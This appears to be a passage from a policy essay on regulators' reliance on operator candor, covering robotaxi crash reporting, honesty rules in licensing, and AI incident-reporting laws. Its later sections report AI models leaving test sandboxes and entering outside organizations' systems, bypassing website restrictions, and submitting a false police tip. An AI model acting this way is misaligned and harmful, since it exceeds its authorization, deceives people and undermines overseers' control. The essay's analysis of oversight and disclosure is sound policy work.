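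If the study's human figures are right, Waymo's true crash rate would match that of human drivers only if the company had left out about two-thirds of its comparable crashes. Omissions on that scale would be hard to hide because many of these crashes involve another driver. Human drivers underreport too. The study cites an estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries, were never reported to the police.

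The study is less informative about the rarest and worst events. Its data contained no fatal crashes, and the researchers assumed that companies had not left any out, because a death would have drawn heavy press coverage. That assumption is reasonable for deaths but much less so for other serious failures. Koopman notes that people thought the woman in the Cruise crash had been run over in a single impact, even though photographs of the scene were public.

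Press coverage is generally a poor substitute for operators' reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared a database of incidents drawn from the media with the collision reports that California requires. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded zero to four autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports a month. The gap somewhat overstates the problem, because California required reports of even trivial damage, which journalists had no reason to cover.

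The clearest evidence that companies miss serious crashes comes from driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, found that Tesla did not know about some crashes involving the system, including severe ones. Tesla's cars can send crash data only if they have a cellular connection and the antenna survives. Tesla mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had gone off, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes.

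Ford had a similar problem. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month later. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate its system, not to report crashes. Since companies have to report only the crashes they have notice of, Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require them to look for crashes whenever they have the technical means.

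These omissions may all have been honest, but they affect the safety figures in the same way as dishonest ones. Broken antennas can bias the figures in the company's favor, since antennas are more likely to break in violent crashes. The remedies differ, though, because better equipment can fix a data failure but not a company's willingness to mislead.

Robotaxi operators have less excuse for missing a crash than a company whose customers own the cars. They run their own fleets, and NHTSA notes that automated vehicles tend to have many sensors and relatively advanced recording. Cruise's reporting problem, for example, did not come from a lack of data. An omission by a robotaxi company is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of poor candor or poor internal control.

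Companies can also lower their published crash figures by using a narrower definition of which crashes count. Senator Markey's office points out that Tesla counts a crash against its Full Self-Driving system only if the system was active at the time or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's order uses a 30-second window. Even if Tesla applies its definition consistently and openly, its figures will leave out some crashes that NHTSA would count.

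### Checking reports against other records

Regulators can rely less on companies' candor by looking for the same events in other sources. NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to see whether companies are reporting the crashes they should. That is apparently how it came to ask Tesla about a fatal crash covered in *The Independent*. In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to identify any data sources for which its crash reporting might be incomplete, in effect asking where Tesla's *q* might be low.

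Independent records also make it possible to estimate *q*. If police files contain 20 serious events and the operator reported 15 of them, the estimate is three-quarters. The true share is probably lower, because a company has more reason to report a crash if a police officer was there. The Austin school district could have provided a better test, since its bus cameras recorded Waymo's cars whether or not the police stopped them.

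Outside records work best for events that other people can see and recognize, so they would be less useful when a car nearly hits someone on an empty street. Even when other people do recognize an event, the news can take days to reach the regulator, as it did with the dragging.

Some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of crash reports. The agency refused, partly because verification would delay the first report, which it wants while the evidence is fresh. That is a good reason not to verify a report before the company files it, but NHTSA could still audit a sample afterward. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), an insurer-funded research group that supported the Teoh study, asked NHTSA for more modest changes: standardized monthly mileage figures by location and a ban on blacking out entire narratives. Those changes would help outsiders calculate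 crash rates, but they would not reveal a crash that a company never reported.

Direct access to vehicle logs would do more, because a regulator could check a random sample of trips for serious events and see how many the operator had reported. The regulator would still need some assurance that the logs were complete, since the operator stores them and usually decides which recordings to keep.

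## Licensing laws that already judge the operator's honesty

A regulator that cannot check every log has to rely partly on what operators tell it, so some licensing laws make honesty a condition of the license. California's rules briefly list misrepresentation as a ground for action against a permit. Britain's new law on self-driving vehicles and the American rules on broadcasting, nuclear power and aviation cover honesty in more detail.

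| Scheme | Who is judged | Main evidence | Who decides | Sanctions | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British self-driving vehicles | The responsible companies, named individuals and senior managers | Safety information given or withheld; perhaps convictions and dealings with other regulators | Government agencies; courts for crimes | Limits on the authorization, suspension, withdrawal, fines, prison | The regulator lifts the suspension, or the company appeals |
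| US broadcasting | The license holder, including for what its parent company withholds | Its filings, compared with the facts | The Federal Communications Commission | Refusal to renew the license | A fresh hearing for any other stations |
| US nuclear power | The reactor operator, its employees and contractors | Information given to the regulator or kept in required records | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission; courts for crimes | Fines, orders, bans on individuals, revocation | The regulator approves a restart |
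| US aviation | Manufacturers, airlines and individual staff | Certification documents, inspections and voluntary reports | The Federal Aviation Administration; courts for crimes | Fines, grounding, loss of delegated tasks or certificates | The regulator approves the repairs |

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets separate requirements for the car and the company. The government may authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally and a company that meets official requirements takes responsibility for how it drives. If nobody in the car is responsible for the driving, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. One company may fill both roles. The Act requires the government to write its rules so that the responsible company and the operator are competent, financially sound and "of good repute". A company whose cars drive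 safely and legally could therefore still be rejected because of its reputation.

The Act doesn't define good repute. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, suggests that criminal convictions, discipline by a professional or regulatory body, and character references might count. For operators, it adds whether they "have misled regulators anywhere in the world". Cruise's admission that it gave NHTSA a false record could have counted against it in Britain under that test. The department left this item off its list for the company responsible for the vehicle. The omission may mean little, since both lists were only examples, but a company that designs the software has at least as much to hide as one that runs the service.

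Good repute is an old concept in British bus and truck licensing, where an unspent conviction for a serious offense counts against an applicant. This standard is harder to apply to a large technology company, which can easily find people to vouch for it and may have misled a regulator without being convicted.

**False and withheld information.** Under section 24, a company commits a criminal offense if it gives the government information that is false or misleading in a way that matters to the safety of its operations. Information meets this test if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent, but the company can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions to avoid the offense.

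Cruise's first report to NHTSA, which described events only up to the collision, would probably fail this test, because the dragging would change most people's view of how the car behaves after a crash. Cruise's silence at its briefings is a harder case. Withholding safety information is an offense only if a regulation or an official notice required the company to provide it, but a misleading statement is an offense even if the company volunteered it. A cautious company might therefore volunteer as little as possible. The government has yet to make the regulations, and it could largely prevent this by using them to require a full account of every serious incident.

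The maximum penalty is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind later kills or seriously injures someone. Because Cruise's car had already injured the pedestrian when the company filed its reports, the longer sentence would have been available only if another car had later dragged somebody.

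The government may require each company to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to answer for the information the company provides. If the company commits an offense, the nominee commits it too, unless the nominee can prove that he or she, and not just the company, took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are also liable if they consent to the offense or connive in it.

An executive who might have gone to prison over Cruise's crash report would have had a strong reason to ask what was missing from the paralegal's draft. Companies might nominate someone with too little authority to get an answer, but the department expects them to choose a senior person, which should help.

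Such severe penalties could also discourage people from speaking to investigators. The Act partly addresses this by generally barring prosecutors from using a person's response to an official notice against them, except in cases about false or withheld information or obstruction. The department also plans to have independent inspectors investigate incidents without assigning blame. The regulator would usually try advice and warnings before formal sanctions, in what the department calls a "learning culture". That approach makes sense for honest mistakes, but a company that hides its mistakes could exploit it.

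**Losing and regaining permission.** The regulator can change, suspend or withdraw an authorization if the company breaks a requirement, or if the vehicle commits a traffic offense or is no longer safe enough. It can also suspend an authorization while it investigates whether any of these has happened. Under the ordinary procedure in Schedule 1 of the Act, it must first notify the company and consider the company's reply. It can lift a suspension at any time, and the company can appeal. But the Act doesn't set out how a company that has misled the regulator can restore its good repute, whereas California's DMV gave Cruise a list of what to provide.

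Nobody has yet tested these rules, which the official text still marked as not in force in May 2026. In June the government opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the safety principles it will use to authorize vehicles. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reports that another consultation, on the drafted framework, was due in the second half of 2026. In its summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027.

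One part of the Act has taken effect, and since May 15, 2026, companies have been able to apply for a permit to carry passengers without a driver. By early September, no operator in London had completed the first stage, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Uber and the British company Wayve had just started selling rides there in self-driving cars, but under ordinary private-hire licenses. Those licenses require a licensed driver in the seat who remains legally responsible, an arrangement much like Tesla's in the Bay Area.

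Britain also divides the decision on passenger permits. The national government grants them, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent to any service in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that Transport for London should have the licensing power itself. The committee found operators' safety claims uncertain, partly because San Francisco's former transportation director had questioned them. It wants Transport for London's guidance to require clear plans for sharing data.

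### Broadcasting: a license lost for lack of candor

The clearest case of a large company losing a license over dishonesty comes from American broadcasting. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, refused to renew RKO General's licenses for three television stations, in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the decision in *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981).

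RKO belonged to General Tire, a manufacturer. In December 1975, a company competing for the Boston license asked the FCC to look into allegations that General Tire had bribed officials and kept secret accounts. RKO replied the next month that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". By then General Tire had been dealing with a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inquiry for months. In February 1976 the SEC opened a formal investigation, and General Tire told its stockholders about the SEC's preliminary findings. RKO did not tell the FCC about those findings until May. In 1977 General Tire admitted to extensive misconduct in a report required by its settlement with the SEC.

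The FCC gave three independent reasons for taking away the Boston license. The court rejected two but held that the third, RKO's lack of candor, was enough. The first rejected reason was that General Tire, in the early 1960s, had bought from companies that it expected to advertise on RKO's stations. The court ruled that the FCC could not apply a new standard to such old conduct. The other was that RKO had knowingly filed false financial reports. RKO denied knowing that they were false, and the FCC had not held a hearing to find out.

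RKO argued that its statements had been technically correct, but the court considered this irrelevant because the problem was what RKO had left out. FCC rules required license applicants to report within 30 days any substantial change that might affect a decision, even if it wasn't covered by any form. Cruise's argument that NHTSA could have asked more questions would have failed under these rules.

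Several other common defenses failed too:

- RKO's officials may not have known what General Tire had done. The court held that RKO was responsible for its submissions wherever in the two companies the information had got stuck.
- Nobody had shown that the FCC was actually misled. The court quoted a 1946 Supreme Court decision: "The fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed."
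- RKO had acted on its lawyers' advice. The court replied that legal advice can't excuse a clear breach of duty.

The court's main reason was that the FCC depended on complete and accurate submissions, because it had to license more than 10,000 stations, each of which applied for renewal every three years. The DMV made a similar point when it suspended Cruise, but it could also cite a dangerous fault. RKO lost its license without any finding that the Boston station had endangered anyone.

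The ruling is narrow. The court let the FCC act without a formal hearing on candor only because RKO's own documents proved the omissions. It set three conditions for skipping such a hearing again: the misconduct must happen in front of the agency and be undeniable, the company must know what it is accused of, and it must have a chance to respond. The dispute over which video Cruise showed the DMV would not have met the first condition, but Cruise's incomplete written reports might have.

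The court also ruled that the Boston finding did not automatically disqualify RKO from keeping its Los Angeles and New York licenses. It sent both cases back to the FCC, which could decide how much weight to give the finding. The FCC had separately ordered hearings on 13 other RKO stations, where the company could present evidence of good programming and other points in its favor. Good programming might be a reason to keep a station on the air, but it is poor evidence that the owner will be honest in the future.

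The RKO dispute began in 1965 with the Los Angeles station, and the court complained about how long it had lasted. RKO gave its misleading reply in January 1976. The Supreme Court declined to hear RKO's appeal more than six years later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court lets license removal stand at Boston TV outlet* (1982). The public could tolerate such a delay over a television station. A regulator that took as long over dangerous cars would have to suspend them before it had proved anything.

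The judges noted that the FCC seemed to treat misconduct by corporate owners more leniently than misconduct by individuals, and they saw little justification for the difference. The FCC called the RKO case unprecedented, and the court expected few similar cases.

Smaller applicants have since lost their chance of a license because of the rule. In *Swan Creek Communications Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, the same court upheld a finding that the partners behind a proposed FM station in Swanton, Ohio, had lacked candor, so it didn't need to decide whether they could afford to build the station. A later FCC decision describes another case in which an administrative law judge relied on the principle that "truth and candor are always in issue" and traced it to the RKO ruling. Refusing a permit for a station that doesn't exist yet is much easier than closing a major one, though these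 cases don't prove that the FCC favors large companies.

### Nuclear power: grading what a company left out

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can respond in more varied ways. Section 50.9 of its reactor regulations requires that the information operators give the agency, and the records they must keep, be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Operators must also notify the NRC within two working days if they identify information with a significant implication for public health and safety. Because they must do this without being asked, the rule comes close to requiring candor as defined here.

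The NRC's notification rule has an important gap, because an operator breaks it only by failing to report information it has recognized as significant. A company that never collects what its contractors saw, as happened at Cruise on the night of the crash, might have nothing to report. The NRC's separate safety and record-keeping rules partly fill the gap.

The NRC's enforcement policy grades violations from Severity Level I, the most serious, to Severity Level IV, with minor violations below that. For inaccurate information, the agency considers what it would have done if it had known the truth. An omission ranks near the top if the missing information would have led the agency to order an immediate safety measure, and lower if it would have prompted only further questions. The NRC also considers whether the violation was willful. It can reduce or waive a fine if the operator found the problem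 itself and corrected it promptly.

This is a sensible way to distinguish between omissions. By that measure Cruise's omission was serious, because a regulator that learned of the dragging on October 3 might have stopped the cars that week. But officials have to guess what they would have done had they known, and the company can dispute the guess.

A separate rule bars individual employees and contractors from deliberately giving the NRC information they know is incomplete or inaccurate, and the agency can ban offenders from nuclear work.

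The best-known test came at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC wanted operators to inspect reactors whose pressure vessel lids were at risk of cracking by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, persuaded the agency to let it keep the reactor running until February 2002. That March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the reactor's pressure.

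The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005 for violations that included running the damaged reactor and giving the agency inaccurate information. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it paid $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, the kind of settlement Cruise later made. Juries convicted two former workers.

The company kept its license. The NRC let the reactor restart in March 2004, after the company replaced the lid and satisfied the agency about its repairs and management. The NRC had examined the company's safety culture as well as the reactor, but it did not wait for the courts to establish who had lied. The company settled the criminal case over its honesty about two years after the restart.

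### Aviation: protected reports and the Boeing case

Aviation regulators have long worried that punishment would make people hide their mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use the reports as evidence for penalties, unless they involve accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will generally waive the penalty if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and did not act deliberately.

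Airlines and manufacturers have a similar arrangement with the FAA. If a company reports its own accidental violation before the agency finds out, stops it at once and agrees on a lasting fix, the FAA normally imposes no fine. This gives companies a reason to report early, but it also requires the FAA to check that they have stopped.

In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed in a protected report to the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks in dozens of jets. It kept flying the jets even after the disclosure, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. The case became public only after FAA inspectors complained to Congress. Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

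Boeing's case shows the limits of voluntary reporting more clearly. Its 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. In its 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than they had told the FAA, and that they did not correct their account. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed therefore left MCAS out of its report, and pilots' manuals left it out too. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

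Protection for accidental mistakes was of little use here, because the two employees had a reason to stay quiet. Boeing had promised airlines that their pilots would need little new training, and full disclosure might have threatened that promise.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, later than many other countries' regulators. It allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the FAA approved new pilot training. The grounding was a response to the crashes, and the conditions for ending it mainly concerned the aircraft. Boeing kept its permission to manufacture planes.

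One sanction did address how far the FAA should rely on Boeing. In November 2019 the agency took over the final safety approval of each new 737 MAX, which it had previously delegated to Boeing employees. It began to hand part of the work back only in September 2025. Concerns about Boeing's manufacturing quality contributed to the delay, so this wasn't purely a penalty for dishonesty. But it was a practical response to a loss of trust, because Boeing could keep working while the FAA did more of the checking. The approach is expensive and works only if the regulator has enough inspectors.

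The criminal case was much less decisive. Boeing's 2021 settlement exceeded $2.5 billion, but most of that was compensation for airlines, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million. Prosecutors said senior management had not facilitated the deception. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee they had charged. Two years later the Justice Department decided Boeing had broken the settlement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department then agreed to drop the prosecution in return for further payments and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025, seven years after the first crash.

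The acquittal shows how hard it can be to hold one person responsible for what a large company failed to say. It doesn't show that Boeing was honest, since the company had already accepted responsibility for its employees' conduct. Britain's system of nominated individuals is meant to make it easier to hold one person responsible, but no British prosecutor has yet used it against a self-driving company.

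Revoking Boeing's permission to build aircraft would have hurt airlines, suppliers and workers who had deceived nobody. The FCC could take away RKO's Boston license because a competitor was ready to run a station there, but Airbus, the only other company that makes large passenger jets on a similar scale, could not have replaced Boeing's output for years. When a company is this hard to replace, the threat of revocation is hard to believe, and the regulator has to rely mostly on smaller sanctions such as closer inspection.

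## What AI companies must disclose about their agents, and what they disclosed in 2026

As of December 2026, no government appears to require a license to deploy a general AI agent, so regulators have none to withdraw. Some laws require the developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. But these laws covered few, if any, of the agent failures that became public in 2026, so most of what outsiders know about those failures depends on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose.

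### No license, but a registration in New York

China has something close to a license for chatbots. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that could sway public opinion. The rules mainly govern content and don't cover agents that a company uses only internally.

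New York's registration requirement starts on January 1, 2027, when its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. The Act applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

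This requirement falls short of a license. The statement has to contain only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, with nothing about safety, and the section doesn't expressly let the state reject a company it distrusts. A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would cost the smallest company covered less than 0.1 percent of its revenue. Even Texas, which licenses robotaxis largely on the company's word, makes the company state that its vehicles meet safety conditions.

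Congress has considered going further. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. An earlier bipartisan House draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

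Neither draft had displaced the state laws by early December. California's law gives way wherever federal law preempts it, so a federal statute could still displace it. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterms but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard. For now, the main federal arrangement is voluntary. In September, leaders of the largest technology companies signed what President Trump called a "constitution" for policing themselves and described as "morally binding".

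### What the reporting laws cover

Of the two American reporting laws, only California's applied during 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers the same frontier models as New York's later RAISE Act. The final RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53's wording but shortens the reporting deadline.

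In Europe, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents if their general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, adds specific deadlines.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
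| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | As in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
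| Penalty for misleading statements | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading or incomplete answers to the Commission |
| Can the authority stop deployment? | No | No, apart from the registration requirement | Yes; the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

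The American definition of an incident is narrow. "Catastrophic" harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an agent breaks into a company's servers and steals its passwords, the developer doesn't have to report it unless the harm reaches that level. Deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. By contrast, NHTSA requires a report of a robotaxi crash that probably caused more than $1,000 in damage.

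Amendments to SB 53 limited some reporting categories to incidents that caused actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers had reason to avoid overwhelming a new office with trivial reports, but they also removed most of the warnings that would come before a disaster.

The deadlines also depend on what the company knows, so neither starts if the company never checks what its agents did. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until it is certain before reporting.

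**Corrections and omissions.** The state laws are weakest on correcting the record. A developer that learns more after filing a report "may file an amended report", but neither law requires it to. NHTSA's rules did require Cruise to update its crash report, although Cruise took a month to do so.

Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and only large developers face the civil penalties. The European rule is closer to a duty of candor because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer, even if everything in it is true. But the rule applies only to answers, so it gives a company no reason to volunteer anything beyond the incidents it must report.

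These laws also require reports from the company that develops the model, which is often not the operator. A business that builds an agent on another company's model usually doesn't have to file them, even if it decides what the agent may do and is the first to see it fail. Robotaxi rules, by contrast, require the company that runs the cars to report their crashes.

**Access to the reports.** Outsiders can't easily check whether developers comply, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymized totals annually from 2027, and New York from 2028. Until then, and possibly afterward, the public won't be able to tell a developer that filed a full report from one that filed nothing.

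SB 53 does have two provisions that could bring out information a company's leaders would rather keep quiet. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical incidents may take serious concerns to the state's attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. According to the Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from this protection. That was a significant loss, because contractors were the first to see evidence of the dragging in the Cruise case.

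### The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic reported another such incident in September, and in October it disclosed a false police tip and other unintended actions.

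| Incident | When it happened | When the company identified it | When those affected learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | Summer 2026, after warning signs in late May | About a week after the reported escape | Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the activity to its tests | July 21 |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | From April 2026 | July 24 | Anthropic sent notices on July 27 but had not reached one organization by July 30 | July 30 |
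| Fourth incident of unauthorized access by Claude | January 2026 | After the July review | Date unclear | September 9 |
| Claude submits a false police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

Under SB 53, Anthropic probably had no duty to report any of its incidents in the table, since no deaths or injuries came to light and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. OpenAI's case is less clear because its models escaped a controlled environment, but the law requires a company to report an escape only if it also involved physical injury or the kind of deception the law describes. The European code may have required more, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

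**OpenAI.** The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own test was responsible for the breach. Someone would probably have traced the breach to OpenAI eventually, so OpenAI's first disclosure is only modest evidence of candor.

OpenAI's full technical report of August 26 is better evidence. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, summarized it in a letter to Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorization as early as late May, but that nobody had escalated it. An outsider would have struggled to discover this, and it made the company look worse. OpenAI also quarantined the research model at the center of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while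 it checked its safeguards.

Cruise had the same weakness in internal control on the night of its crash. If a regulator had asked OpenAI's leaders in June whether their agents were under control, the leaders might have sincerely given a wrong answer.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the search and reviewed 141,006 test runs. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's production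 data.

The first two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The incidents might have stayed secret if Anthropic had said nothing, so its disclosure is stronger evidence of candor than OpenAI's first announcement. Anthropic also notified the organizations within three days of identifying the incidents.

Its detection was much worse. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic called its search "proactive", which is fair in that no victim had complained, but the search started only after a competitor's announcement. Casar observed that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

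In his September 2 letter, Casar also listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered in its reply to an earlier letter. He asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorized environment, whether Anthropic had told anyone, and whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also objected that Anthropic had withheld its logs, so nobody outside the company could test its assurance that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behavior. Anthropic said it withheld most transcripts to protect the affected organizations, although it promised to publish one in redacted form. That is a sound reason to withhold names and security details from the public, but a weaker one for withholding the logs from an investigator who can keep them confidential.

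Anthropic could lawfully leave questions unanswered, because a letter from a member of Congress is not a subpoena. Even a company that volunteers a lot of information can be selective about what it discloses.

A week after Casar's letter, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that the incident dated from January and that the July review had missed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the company had searched far more widely by the time it disclosed this incident, that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations, and that Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

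The July review had therefore found three of at least four incidents. The company corrected its count publicly, as candor requires. But the undercount shows why a regulator shouldn't treat even an honest company's first count as complete, especially when nobody else can see the company's records.

Anthropic also changed its description of the models' behavior. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making the models behave as intended). In September it wrote that Claude's actions "were misaligned", though within a narrow scope. It also reported that one model still took offensive actions after researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic maintained that the behavior was unlikely in ordinary use and that Claude had never tried to conceal what it had done. Outsiders could not confirm those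 judgments from the published material alone, but a company intent on protecting its first account would have been unlikely to publish the test result.

### Government websites and the false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases from tests and everyday work at the company. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in several others it worked around restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier breaches.

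Anthropic told each affected agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company had already added monitoring over the summer, including a system that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a person. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive to AI companies to secure their systems.

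No law is known to have required the October report, but Casar had been asking since August how often Anthropic's models exceeded their authority. The report contained part of the answer but no total for the year.

Late on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote in a Philadelphia police tip form for unsolved murders that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model had been carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had instructed it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

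Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. Two days later, Anthropic published its report, and the police issued a statement calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

The delay was actually 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to learn what its model had done, which was a failure of monitoring, and another nine to tell the police. Only those nine days bear directly on candor. They are fewer than the 15 that the CPUC waited for Cruise's full account, and Cruise had known about the dragging since the first morning. But Anthropic had taken only three days to notify the victims of the July breaches. It may have needed the extra time to check the facts or prepare notices to several agencies.

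The police website had marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic deserves little credit for that, because the spam filter wasn't its safeguard. Until the police heard from Anthropic, they had no particular reason to check whether a false witness had affected a murder investigation. Being slow to find a false statement does the same damage to the person who receives it as being slow to disclose it, so a reporting deadline that runs from discovery deals with only part of the problem.

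### METR's check on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months under its own safety policy. In November 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that the August report had understated how much Anthropic's AI research was accelerating. METR saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

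An understatement in August may have been an honest misjudgment of something hard to measure, and METR's finding doesn't establish an intent to mislead. California's law would excuse such a statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. But the episode shows that a voluntary report can be misleading even when a company publishes it on schedule and in detail.

Anthropic showed considerable openness by letting METR see its internal data, since this led to public criticism of the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. That may be a legitimate safety reason, but it means the public must rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. METR's word is more credible here because METR had less to gain from a reassuring answer.

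METR works by agreement with the companies it reviews, whereas the European Commission can demand information and fine a company that withholds it.

### The European Commission's questions

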